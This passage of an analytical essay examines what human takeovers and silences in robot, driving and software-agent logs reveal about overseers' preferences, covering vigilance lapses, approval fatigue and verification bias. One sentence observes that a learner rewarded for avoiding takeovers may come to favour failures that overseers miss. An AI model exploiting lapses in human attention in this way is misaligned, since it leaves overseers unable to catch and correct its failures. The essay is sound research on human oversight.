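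Wang and colleagues also say their results show that corrections are non-Markovian. The comparison does not establish this. Both networks received the whole sequence of movements, so it shows the benefit of more features, not a longer memory. Both also received the rest of the robot's planned path, which the person making the correction never saw. A fair test of memory would compare a network given data from only the present moment with one also given data from the past.

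### What timing adds to the correction

A correction already reveals a good deal about what the person wanted, so timing is useful only if it adds something. Wang and colleagues tested this by trying to infer the correct hole in three ways:

- The *when* model considers every spot on a grid over the board and asks how likely a correction at that moment would have been if the hole were there. If the arm was heading straight for a spot when the person stopped it, that spot is a poor candidate.
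- The *where* model uses the position at which the person grasped the gripper and the direction and speed of their first push. It predicts where they will let go, and infers the hole from that.
- The *combined* model multiplies the two probabilities, with a weight on each:

P(hole) ∝ P(time of correction | hole)^0.8 × P(first push | hole)^0.2

For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combined model was more accurate than either of the other models. When the data also included corrections from the last tenth of the path, the combined model did worse than the *where* model. By that point in the path, people were usually grasping the gripper near the correct hole, so its position was already good evidence of which hole was correct.

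The weights help explain why timing did harm rather than having no effect. Wang and colleagues chose 0.8 because it worked best for corrections in the first 80% of the path. With a weight of zero on timing, the combined model would be the same as the *where* model, so a weight chosen for late corrections could have avoided most of the harm.

Timing added nothing when the model knew where the person had let go of the gripper, because people usually released it very close to the hole. The moment of a takeover was therefore useful in this task mainly at the very start of a correction, when a robot might want to guess the person's goal and start helping. It is less useful to an engineer who studies the log afterwards and already has the release point.

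This conclusion may not hold for preferences that can't be inferred from the end of a correction. Everyone in the experiment wanted the shape in the hole of the same colour. If some people had also wanted the arm to keep away from a glass on the way, the moment of the takeover might have revealed that preference, but the release point would not have.

### Turning the moments before a takeover into preferences

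Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use the same experiment to learn a value function from what happened before and after a takeover. The study covers 876 corrections from the first 90% of the path. These are only about a quarter of the total, so most corrections fell outside the range in which timing had helped to identify the hole.

The method turns each takeover into pairs of situations, one of which the person supposedly preferred. After the takeover, it assumes that the corrected motion was better than the motion the robot had planned. It can compare the two paths as wholes or at 30 matching points. Before the takeover, Wang and Fitzgerald try two hypotheses about how the person's opinion of the robot changed:

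- *Decreasing*: each moment was worse than the one before it, until the person stepped in.
- *Peak and drop*: things improved up to some unseen peak and then got worse. The method guesses where the peak was, fits the values, and repeats the two steps until the guess settles.

In the peg episode, the peak-and-drop hypothesis seems right, because the arm was moving well until it drifted. Under the decreasing hypothesis, the arm's first second would rank above its sixth, even though the arm had come closer to the left hole in between.

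For each pair, the model gives the probability that the person preferred situation a to situation b:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / σ)

V is the learned value function, and σ allows for noise in the preferences. Nobody can observe the true values, so Wang and Fitzgerald evaluate V by how well it identifies the correct hole and predicts how many seconds remain before a takeover. Lower scores are better on both tasks, and zero would be perfect.

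| Pairs used for training | Error in identifying the hole | Error in predicting the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| After the takeover, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| After the takeover, matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before, decreasing, neighbouring moments | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before, decreasing, all earlier and later moments | 0.22 | 1.14 seconds |
| Before, peak and drop, neighbouring moments | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |
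| Before, peak and drop, all moments on each side | 0.50 | 1.20 seconds |

The error in identifying the hole measures how far the inferred probabilities were from a target centred on the correct hole. The timing errors are averages over several settings of the forecasting model.

The correction was best for finding the goal, and the lead-up to the takeover was best for predicting its timing. Wang and Fitzgerald call the two sources complementary and combined the best version of each. The combination was reliably better than a version of MILE adapted to the same data, but it did not differ significantly from matching points alone at finding the goal, or from the decreasing hypothesis alone at predicting the takeover. It lets one system do both jobs, but it does not show that timing helps to infer the goal once the correction is available.

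The scores are also weak evidence of whether either hypothesis describes people's opinions correctly. Training adjusted the values to make the pairs fit the true hole better than the other candidates, so the values need not match what the person thought. The method identified the hole fairly well under both hypotheses, even though they contradict each other about the early part of a run.

Another weakness of the forecasts is that every run in the data ended in a takeover, so the model only had to predict when it would come, not whether. Wang and Fitzgerald found that shuffling the order of the learned values made most forecasts worse, which suggests that the trend before a takeover matters. But the order may also indicate how far along its path the arm is, and none of the six models compared predicted the takeover solely from how long the arm had been moving.

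Most of the methods worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald present this as evidence that the values generalise across users. We would also expect this result when everyone has the same task, so it doesn't show whether the method could detect that two people want different things.

Using pairs from after a takeover assumes that people's corrections improve on the robot's plan. This was reasonable at Yale, where people pushed the arm by hand and usually finished at the right hole. It would be riskier with the controls Teegavarapu and colleagues used. By their agent's standard, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of cases, so many step-by-step comparisons would wrongly rank the person's action above the robot's.

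### Takeovers on the road

Drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to any fault. Wang and Zhou sorted takeovers recorded on real roads by what the driver did next. In about 60%, the driver turned, changed lanes or stopped for a traffic light or sign. In many of these, the car may have been driving well for someone who wanted to go straight on. The 60% figure is approximate, because reviewers who relabelled a sample agreed with the original labels 79% of the time.

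Wang and Zhou removed these takeovers and asked what predicts the rest when a car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. Their main measure is *looming*, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car closing at 5 metres a second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming of 0.10 per second.

They first fitted a model of how people brake after taking over. Then, for the period before the takeover, they calculated how a human driver would have handled the last second from the same starting point. If the simulated driver would have reduced the looming to 0.09 and the actual figure is 0.10, the car has an *excess looming* of 0.01. Excess looming measures recent history, because it depends on what the car did or failed to do in that second.

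In 1,887 episodes, 308 of which ended with the assistance switching off, each extra 0.01 of excess looming raised the odds of a switch-off in the next quarter-second by about 20%. But including excess looming improved prediction only slightly. Wang and Zhou scored each model by how often it assigned a higher risk to a quarter-second that ended in a switch-off than to one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. A model based on the present situation, including how fast the looming was changing, scored 0.756. Adding excess looming raised the score to 0.765, while adding the raw measurements from the previous second instead lowered it to 0.745.

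A nearly Markovian model does almost as well as one with a memory, probably because the closing speed and the gap already capture most of the danger. The study followed each episode for at most three seconds, so it could not have detected whether a driver had tired of a long wait. With an alarm set to sound in about 5% of the episodes without a takeover, even the better model caught only 148 of the 308 switch-offs, and only 90 of them at least a second ahead.

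### Reasons for stopping software agents

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with an agent that operates a web browser. When participants explained afterwards why they had stepped in, they described both single faults and runs of poor progress. Sometimes the agent clicked on the wrong thing or acted too early, and sometimes it repeated a useless action until the user broke the loop.

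Participants also took over for reasons other than a single fault or a run of poor progress. Some did so before a step that the agent might get wrong, particularly if the step was irreversible. Others discovered what they wanted by watching the agent. A person who asked for toothpaste might not realise that the brand mattered until the agent was about to choose one. Until then, the agent had done nothing wrong by its instructions, and the user may not have had a settled preference.

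Huq and colleagues also sorted users into four groups by their habits. One group hardly ever intervened, one intervened often, and one made short corrections and gave control back. Users in the fourth group tended to step in late and finish the task themselves. The categories are tentative because the study had only 20 users and the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance, but they suggest that a late takeover can reflect how someone likes to work.

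These takeovers were hard to predict. Humans intervened at 37 of 251 steps. The best model flagged 16 steps and was right about 8. Its overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In a separate check, removing the record of the user's earlier actions lowered one model's accuracy from 81% to 76%. This is some evidence that history matters, but the record may help because it reveals the user's habits rather than how well the agent has been doing.

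Programmers mostly report stopping an agent because of where its work is heading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and let them choose several reasons for intervening:

| Reason | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
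| It changed more than the developer had asked | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The three most common reasons usually concern a series of actions. An agent that misunderstands a task may open, edit and test files competently for several minutes before the developer sees that it is solving the wrong problem. The mistake was its initial interpretation of the task, not the last edit before the takeover. The two least common reasons in the table concern a single action that the agent has not yet carried out.

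These figures count developers rather than interruptions, so a developer who stops a risky command once a year counts the same as one who does so every day. People may also remember a clear reason for a decision they made on a vague sense that something was wrong.

### What the moment condemns

The peg episode could have gone in several ways that end with a takeover at the tenth second:

| What happened | What the overseer objected to | Machine rows at fault |
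|---|---|---|
| The arm hit the rim of the hole in the eighth second, then recovered | One bad move | A few rows in the eighth second |
| The arm hovered over the board from the fourth second | Lack of progress | The hovering as a whole, but no particular row |
| The arm was about to lower the peg onto a loose cable | What would happen next | Possibly none |
| The arm was working well, but the overseer wanted to place this peg personally | Nothing about the arm | None |

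In all four cases, the overseer preferred taking control to letting the arm continue. The timing of a takeover cannot establish more than this without further assumptions. The overseer is choosing between two futures, and the arm's past behaviour matters because it affects what the overseer expects. Someone who has watched an arm hover for six seconds has good reason to think it will keep hovering.

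Engineers who want to learn from the choice itself should therefore compare what the person did after taking over with what the machine would have done. At Yale the rest of the robot's path was known, but for most robots engineers would have to simulate it. The end point of a correction is usually better evidence than its individual steps, because people may handle the controls badly and still reach the right place.

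An engineer needs a reason to mark the rows before a takeover as bad, such as a visible collision or a long period without progress. A stall also needs a different label from a collision. Hovering for one second may be the right way to line up a peg, so marking every hovering row as bad could make the arm rush. The value function needs the time spent hovering as an input to learn that only prolonged hovering is a problem.

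## Silence: when not taking over means approval

Most of a takeover log is silence, in that the overseer does not take over. The peg episode has 200 machine rows before the grab, and a good robot may run for an hour without anyone touching it. If engineers could read all this silence as approval, they would have far more training data than the corrections provide. But silence can mean approval only if the first premise of the usual inference holds and the overseer was watching.

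### What a learner gains from silence

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presented Expert Intervention Learning, which the team expanded the following year. The earlier HG-DAgger trained only on data recorded while the human was in control. Spencer and colleagues argue that this teaches a machine to recover from trouble but not to avoid it.

In one small counterexample, a machine can take one of two routes. One is safe, and the other leads to a place where the expert always takes over and steers the machine out. A policy that takes the bad route every time and copies the expert's recovery perfectly makes no errors by HG-DAgger's measure, yet the expert has to step in on every run.

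Expert Intervention Learning adds a reason to choose the safe route. It gives each action a score Q, where high is bad, and training penalises scores on the wrong side of the threshold B:

- max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for each row that the overseer left alone
- max(0, B − Q(s, a)) for each row shortly before a takeover

The method needs both kinds of row. With only the rows before takeovers, it could score every action above B without penalty. The silent rows supply the examples of acceptable behaviour.

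Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a real one-tenth-scale car taking a sharp right-hand corner. The car's planner looked 15 steps ahead, so they marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad and everything earlier as good enough. They compared it with HG-DAgger and with plain copying of full human demonstrations.

| | Expert Intervention Learning | HG-DAgger | Copying demonstrations |
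|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of human driving before the car reliably avoided collisions | 311 | 223 | Over 1,680 (never did) |
| Total steps of driving | 1,120 | 560 | Over 1,680 |
| Jerkiness of the final policy (human driver: 0.0114) | 0.0135 | 0.0217 | 0.0090 |

With HG-DAgger, the car stopped colliding sooner but weaved from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attributed the weaving to training mostly on sharp recoveries. Their own method also learned from the smooth stretches where the expert had not intervened, which gave it a more balanced set of examples. In simulation, it also needed less data than the other methods to reach a given level of performance.

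The comparison does not isolate the value of silence, because HG-DAgger lacks both the silent rows and the rows marked bad. The conditions also suited the first premise unusually well. Each run lasted only 50–70 steps, and the human supervisor had trained to step in at about the same level of danger every time.

Two of the simulations suggest what happens when the expert intervenes too rarely or inconsistently. In one, the researchers varied how bad an action had to be before a simulated expert stepped in. With a very passive expert, the learner received no corrections or demonstrations and failed to learn. In the other, a racing game, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it let some bad driving pass and interrupted some good driving. Both intervention methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer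 and colleagues think a novice human might have a similar effect.

### Four reasons for staying silent

Suppose the arm drifts towards the right-hand hole and nobody grabs it. There are at least four possible explanations:

- *Approval*: the overseer saw the drift and was content with it, perhaps because either hole would do.
- *Failure to see*: the overseer was watching but could not tell that the arm was off course.
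- *Lapse*: the overseer was reading a message, or looking at the arm while thinking about something else.
- *Holding back*: the overseer saw the drift and disliked it, but did not want to cause another stoppage.

An overseer may not take over because they approve, cannot see the fault, are holding back, or have stopped paying attention. The log looks the same in all four cases, but only the first supports the usual inference that silence means approval. The size of the fault affects the other three differently. An overseer who cannot see a slight drift will probably notice a large one, and one who is holding back will usually act if the arm is about to break something. During a lapse in attention, the size of the fault makes no difference unless it is dramatic enough to regain the person's attention.

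Psychologists use this difference to separate the explanations. They show people signals of many strengths and plot how often people respond to each strength. The result, a *psychometric curve*, is usually S-shaped, and each cause of silence changes it in its own way:

| Cause of silence | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Approval or holding back | The curve moves to the right, so people respond only to larger faults |
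| Failure to see | The curve rises less steeply |
| Lapses | The curve levels off below 100%, even for the largest faults |

If an overseer is inattentive 30% of the time and never acts during a lapse, the psychometric curve for takeovers levels off at 70%. Approval and holding back share a row in the table because both raise the point at which the person acts, so an engineer can't tell from the curve whether someone accepted a drift or merely put up with it.

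### Lapses during long watches

Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the *vigilance decrement*, and laboratory research on it began with Norman Mackworth's work in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or even prevent it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

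Researchers have disagreed about why detections decline since they first applied signal detection theory to the problem. In 1963, one pair of researchers attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, another pair attributed it to a loss of sensitivity, and a third suggested that observers sometimes stop attending. Klein and Feltmate point out that this last possibility is hard to test because a period without any responses lowers both hits and false alarms, and so looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

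The hit rate and false-alarm rate are not enough to determine the unknowns in a model with lapses. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that these rates are only two numbers, while the model has four unknowns: sensitivity, the criterion, the lapse rate and how often people respond by guessing during a lapse.

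McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used psychometric curves to compare the first and last parts of a visual watching task in 99 young adults. In the last part, participants had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a similar task with 356 people. It found strong evidence for the stricter criterion and the lapses, but also strong evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The same paper reanalyses an earlier study and attributes its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model. Lapses and criterion shifts are therefore the better-supported explanations, and both produce silences that a learner could mistake for approval.

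Gyles and colleagues also show that lapses can increase without much change in the recorded responses. They asked people to imagine they were security officers watching a computer network. Four numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds, and participants pressed a key if the numbers as a group suggested malicious activity. Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, the estimated lapse rate among 180 people rose from 5% to 7%. Yet the hit rate and false-alarm rate each fell by only about one percentage point, with no clear evidence of a real change in either. One reason is that participants became better at judging the numbers while they were attending.

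The model estimates that people in this experiment still pressed the key in 70% of their lapses at the start and 56% at the end. Pressing a key every few seconds can become a habit, but seizing a robot arm probably does not, so it seems more reasonable to assume that an overseer who lapses will not take over. The low lapse rate may not carry over to takeovers either, because a 12-minute task with a new judgement every 1.5 seconds leaves little time to drift off, unlike a night shift beside a robot that rarely fails.

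### Why rare failures are easier to miss

An overseer may miss a larger share of failures when the machine fails less often. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people looked for a slightly enlarged disc in a row of six. The share of displays with an enlarged disc varied from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms were both more frequent when enlarged discs were more common, as we would expect if people then needed less evidence to report one.

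Rational overseers would do the same. Take someone with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss 9 times as costly as a false alarm, and who always uses the cut-off with the lowest expected cost:

| | Machine fails in 10% of runs | Machine fails in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, c | 0 | 1.2 |
| Failures missed | 16% | 58% |
| Silent runs that are bad | 2.1% | 0.6% |

When the machine improves, the overseer misses most of its failures, although neither their eyesight nor their preference has changed. A smaller share of silent runs is bad, but mostly because the machine fails less often. Silence lowers an engineer's estimate of the chance of failure from 10% to 2.1% with the worse machine, but only from 1% to 0.6% with the better one.

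### Seeing a problem and holding back

Operators can also stay silent when a problem seems obvious. For *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) built an animated character that listens to people talk about topics such as a recent holiday and gives short replies to keep them talking. A remote operator could listen in and speak through the character. In pilot experiments, the researchers told operators to take over whenever they personally felt that the speaker had lost interest or the conversation was breaking down.

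Nearly half of the operators never took over, even when the conversation had apparently failed and the speaker had been silent for a long time. A learner that treated not taking over as approval would have inferred that these operators were satisfied with everything the character did.

Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have had time to get used to the system, may have felt that interrupting a conversation was rude, or may have been unable to judge when to step in. Only the concern about rudeness is clearly a case of holding back. The pilot did not test these explanations against one another, so it shows that silence can be common during apparent failures, but not why. It would have helped to ask the operators afterwards to mark where each conversation went wrong. If they marked the long pauses, that would show they could recognise the problem, at least in hindsight.

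The researchers responded by having the system prompt the operator, for example after four seconds of silence or two very short replies in a row. In the main experiment, operators could take over only when prompted. Speakers rated this version as more empathetic and more interested than the fully automatic one. But the researchers' rules largely determined when operators took over, so the timing reveals even less about the operators' own standards than it did in the pilot.

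### How many silent episodes are bad

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silent episode was bad. Let b be the base rate of bad episodes, and let H and F be an attentive overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Let λ be the *lapse rate*, the share of episodes in which the overseer pays no attention, and assume that the overseer never takes over during a lapse.

To take over from a bad episode, the overseer has to be attending and also has to recognise the fault, which happens with probability (1 − λ)H. All other bad episodes pass in silence. The same reasoning applies to good episodes, with F in place of H:

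P(silence | bad) = 1 − (1 − λ)H
P(silence | fine) = 1 − (1 − λ)F

Weighting each by how common such episodes are gives

P(bad | silence) = b[1 − (1 − λ)H] / {b[1 − (1 − λ)H] + (1 − b)[1 − (1 − λ)F]}

Suppose the machine fails in 5% of episodes, and an attentive overseer takes over in 95% of the bad episodes and 2% of the good ones. If the overseer is always attentive, silent bad episodes make up 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of all episodes and silent good ones make up 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so 0.27% of silent episodes are bad. If the overseer is inattentive in 30% of episodes and never takes over in those, the figure is 1.8%.

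In 1,000 episodes the machine fails 50 times. Without lapses, two or three of these failures pass in silence. With a lapse rate of 30%, about 17 do. They make up only 1.8% of the silent episodes but about a third of all failures, and a learner that treats silence as approval labels them acceptable. If training also rewards the machine for avoiding takeovers, it may favour these failures.

Lapses also distort the measurements of the overseer. They lower the recorded hit rate from 95% to 66.5% and the recorded false-alarm rate from 2% to 1.4%. Putting these rates into the formulas for d′ and c makes the same person look less perceptive and much more reluctant to act. The last column of the table shows the relative costs an engineer would infer, assuming that the overseer knows the base rate and chooses the best cut-off.

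| Lapse rate | Silent episodes that are bad | Apparent d′ | Apparent c | Apparent cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27% | 3.7 | 0.20 | 8.9 times |
| 10% | 0.77% | 3.2 | 0.52 | 3.7 times |
| 30% | 1.8% | 2.6 | 0.89 | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.3 | 1.19 | 1.3 times |

Every row describes an overseer with the same eyesight and the same preference. At a lapse rate of 30%, an engineer who ignored lapses when reading the log would mistake inattention for tolerance and conclude that the overseer minds failures about a fifth as much as they really do.

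The formula treats each episode as either fully watched or fully missed. But someone who looks away for two seconds will often still catch the fault late, so short lapses add to the takeover delay instead of producing silence. The formula also assumes that lapses are equally common in good and bad episodes. An overseer who looks away only when the arm is doing something easy will miss fewer failures than the formula predicts, while one who looks away when several robots need help at once may miss more.

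### Silence with good and poor robots

Wang and colleagues recommend that engineers be less ready to treat the lack of a correction as approval when the robot is highly competent. They base this on their experiment with scripted good and poor robots, in which planned failures made up 7.1% of uncorrected trials with the good robot and 4.1% with the poor one.

These shares conflict with the paper's own error rates. The published miss rates already include failures missed through inattention, so λ is set to zero. The formula then gives about 1% for the good robot and 26% for the poor one, which is the opposite order.

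If the paper swapped the labels on the miss rate and this share, that would explain the conflict. It would also be explained if the labels are correct but the two robots' figures are swapped for both measures. Swapped figures would imply about 1,409 corrections to the poor robot and 567 to the good one, which is fairly close to the 1,411 and 539 listed in the paper's appendix.

| Reading of the published figures | Good robot: predicted | Good robot: reported | Poor robot: predicted | Poor robot: reported |
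|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.0% | 7.1% | 26% | 4.1% |
| The two measures exchanged | 2.6% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| The two robots exchanged | 4.0% | 4.1% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The percentages are the share of uncorrected trials that were planned failures, and all the predictions use the published rates of needless corrections. Either swap brings the predicted and reported figures close together, and only the original data could show which mistake occurred, if either did. This hardly matters for the advice here, because under both corrected readings, uncorrected trials were more often planned failures with the poor robot. An engineer who labels every uncorrected run as good will therefore make more mistakes with a poor robot than with a good one.

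The advice still holds in a weaker form. Under both corrected readings, people missed a larger share of the good robot's failures, 7.1% against 4.1% in one and 11.3% against 2.8% in the other. This fits the finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. So silence is weaker evidence about any given run of the good robot, but the good robot fails so much less often that its silent runs are still safer to trust.

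### A change in how people watch

Users can choose how closely to supervise a coding agent, and that choice affects what their silence means. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can switch to automatic approval and interrupt if they see a problem. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns.

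Anthropic attributes the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions to a change in how people oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The two trends would contradict each other if they were read as statements of preference, because the first suggests that experienced users tolerate more and the second suggests that they tolerate less.

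An example shows how this can happen without any change in preference. Suppose a user objects to something in 12 of every 100 turns, both as a beginner and later. The interruption figures match Anthropic's, and the others are invented:

| In 100 turns | As a new user | As an experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an action when asked for approval | 7 | 3 |
| Interrupts the agent | 5 | 9 |
| Total objections | 12 | 12 |

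A log that recorded only interruptions would suggest that this person had become almost twice as strict.

Anthropic's data do not prove that preferences stayed the same, but an engineer cannot treat the trend as evidence that users have become stricter, because other differences could produce it. People who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten. They may also bring harder tasks, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on complex work.

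The takeover rate can also fall because the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic regards the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. Some of them must be, since interrupting for a good reason requires noticing something. But about 91% of their turns pass without an interruption, and the data do not show how many of those turns anyone watched. A user could easily follow the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, from start to finish. But by early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch an agent closely for that long.

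Requiring approval for every action does not guarantee attention either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop looking closely at what they approve. The log then contains an explicit yes for an action the user may never have read.

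## Needless takeovers and the outcome nobody saw

The last premise of the usual inference is that the overseer would not have acted if the behaviour had been acceptable. To test this, an engineer has to know what the machine would have done next, but the takeover prevents anyone from finding out. A miss is visible, because the overseer leaves the arm alone and the peg ends up in the wrong hole. But if the overseer grabs the arm and guides the peg into the left hole, it ends up there whether or not the arm was about to fail, so necessary takeovers (hits) and needless ones (false alarms) look the same in the log.

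Suppose an arm makes 1,000 attempts and its overseer takes over in 170 of them:

| | Overseer takes over | Overseer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would have failed | ? | 20 |
| Machine would have succeeded | ? | 810 |
| Total | 170 | 830 |

An engineer can fill in the right-hand column by checking where the pegs ended up, but knows only the total for the left-hand column. If every takeover was needed, the overseer caught 170 of 190 failures, a hit rate of 89%, and raised no false alarms. If none was needed, the hit rate is zero and the false-alarm rate is 17%. The log is consistent with both extremes and everything between them. A learner that treats every takeover as justified is assuming the first extreme.

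### The same gap in medical tests

Medical researchers often have a similar gap in their data. They measure a new test's accuracy by comparing it with a *gold standard*, the most reliable test available, which may be expensive or invasive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of an exercise stress test for heart disease. Doctors usually send people who test positive for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Most people who test negative never have one, so nobody learns how many of them are ill. Statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*.

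*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two effects of checking only the positive results of a test. The test seems to catch a larger share of disease than it does, because the cases it missed are never counted. It also seems to raise more false alarms, because healthy people who tested negative aren't counted either. In a takeover log, the takeovers are the positive results, and they are the ones that go unchecked. An engineer who leaves out every run with an unknown outcome leaves out all the takeovers, so the overseer appears to have caught none of 20 failures.

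Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compare several ways to correct the bias. One calculates the disease rate among checked patients with a given test result and applies it to unchecked patients with the same result. Another weights each checked patient by one divided by their probability of being checked.

Both approaches would work for takeovers if engineers could check some of them. Suppose they pick 34 of the 170 takeovers at random, establish what would have happened without each one, and find that 16 were needed. Each checked takeover represents five, so about 80 of the 170 were needed. The hit rate is 80 out of 100, and the false-alarm rate is 90 out of 900. If they check none, neither approach works, because the weight would be one divided by zero.

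The corrections also assume that, among cases with the same test result, the decision to check does not depend on the hidden outcome. Engineers who investigate only the takeovers that looked dangerous break this assumption and will overestimate how many were needed.

Estimates can also be unstable when few cases are checked. One of Arifin and Yusof's data sets covers 900 patients who had a breast-cancer test, but only 88 had a biopsy, so each checked patient represents many others. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) scored a test's accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. In one simulated data set, the corrected score varied between 0.55 and 0.85 as the number of known missed cases changed from zero to four. Similarly, if engineers check 10 of 100 takeovers, finding two needless ones instead of none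 raises their estimate for all 100 from 0 to 20.

### Two standards for a needless takeover

Before checking any takeovers, engineers have to decide what "needless" means. It could mean that the task would have succeeded anyway, or that the overseer would, on reflection, have accepted the behaviour.

These standards can conflict when a self-driving car approaches stationary traffic and waits longer to brake than most people would. The frightened passenger takes control and brakes, although the car would have stopped two metres short on its own. The takeover is a false alarm by the standard of task success, but a hit by the standard of reflective acceptance if the passenger would still object to being driven that way after learning that the car would have stopped in time.

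Task success has the advantages that anyone can check it and that it does not depend on what the overseer says later. But reflective acceptance also leaves room for false alarms, because people can recognise their own mistakes. An overseer who grabbed the arm because a poor camera angle made it seem off course may watch a recording from above and agree that nothing was wrong. The standard therefore need not be circular, even though people could defend every takeover by saying that they disliked what they saw.

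Inferring preferences requires this second standard, because preferences are also judgements made with a clear view and enough time. People care about more than success. Wang and colleagues list task progress, safety and the user's own preferences among the reasons people correct robots.

The passenger's fear complicates the case because it may rest on a false belief. If they were afraid only because they thought the brakes had failed, they might accept the same braking once they trusted the car. In that case, the takeover was needless by both standards, and the right remedy might be a display showing that the car has seen the queue. If they would be frightened even knowing the car would stop, they prefer earlier braking, and the car should learn that preference.

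The choice of standard can change the result completely. Imagine 100 rides. In 5 the car would crash, in 15 it would succeed but brake in a way the passenger hates, and in 80 it would drive well. The passenger takes over only in the 20 rides where the car would crash or brake badly.

| | Judged by task success | Judged by the passenger's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
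| False-alarm rate | 15 of 95 | 0 of 80 |
| Share of takeovers that were needed | 25% | 100% |

An engineer who filtered the data by task success would discard the 15 takeovers that show something about the passenger's comfort and keep the 5 that show only that the passenger does not want to crash.

When used as evidence about preferences, studies that judge takeovers by task success will therefore tend to overcount false alarms. They will also undercount misses, because a passenger who silently puts up with frightening braking is counted as having decided correctly. Task success is still the right standard for studying whether people can predict failure, and crashes matter more than comfort to a safety regulator.

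The two standards were unusually close in the Yale experiment with good and poor robots, because Wang and colleagues promised participants more pay for successful placements. The readability of the arm's motion had no significant effect on the rate of needless corrections, so there is no clear sign that people often stopped successful runs because they disliked the route. Some participants might still have disliked an arm that headed for several wrong holes before reaching the right one.

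### How many takeovers were needed

The published Yale rates also show what share of takeovers were needed, judged by task success. Each person with the good robot faced 16 planned failures and 48 planned successes. On average, they corrected 97.2% of the failures, or about 15.6, and 9.8% of the successes, or about 4.7, so about 77% of their takeovers were needed. With the poor robot, the same calculation gives 42.6 needed takeovers and 0.3 needless ones, so 99% were needed.

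These rates conflict with other figures in the paper, as earlier sections explained, but the two possible corrections hardly change the comparison:

| Reading of the published figures | Good robot: takeovers needed | Poor robot: takeovers needed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 77% | 99% |
| Miss rates exchanged with shares of uncorrected trials, and needless rates likewise | 83% | 98% |
| Miss rates exchanged between the robots | 75% | 99% |

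The good robot's takeovers are less reliable evidence of failure in every row, mainly because it failed less often. If b is the base rate of failure, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

P(needed | takeover) = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

If an overseer catches 95% of failures and needlessly stops 5% of good runs, 98% of their takeovers will be needed when the machine fails in 75% of runs. Only half will be needed when it fails in 5% of runs. Lapses don't change these proportions if they are equally common in good and bad runs, because they remove the same share of needed and needless takeovers.

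Needless takeovers can be common even if the overseer makes no errors of judgement. Take the rational overseer from the discussion of silence, who has a d′ of 2 and considers a miss 9 times as costly as a false alarm:

| In 1,000 runs | Machine fails in 10% | Machine fails in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 227 | 18 |
| Takeovers that were needed | 84 | 4 |
| Share needed | 37% | 23% |

This person should step in whenever the chance of failure passes 10%, though the machine would usually have succeeded without them. The fifth premise therefore fails in most of their takeovers, even though they are acting exactly in line with their preferences. A takeover from a reliable machine is better evidence that the overseer thought the risk was too high than that the machine was about to fail.

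### What a needless takeover teaches

Wang and colleagues argue that needless corrections do less harm than missed ones. Someone who needlessly grabs the robot's arm still guides the shape to the correct hole, which gives the robot a valid example of the task. But a missed failure may teach the robot that a wrong placement is acceptable. They conclude that designers could reasonably try to reduce misses even if people then make more needless corrections.

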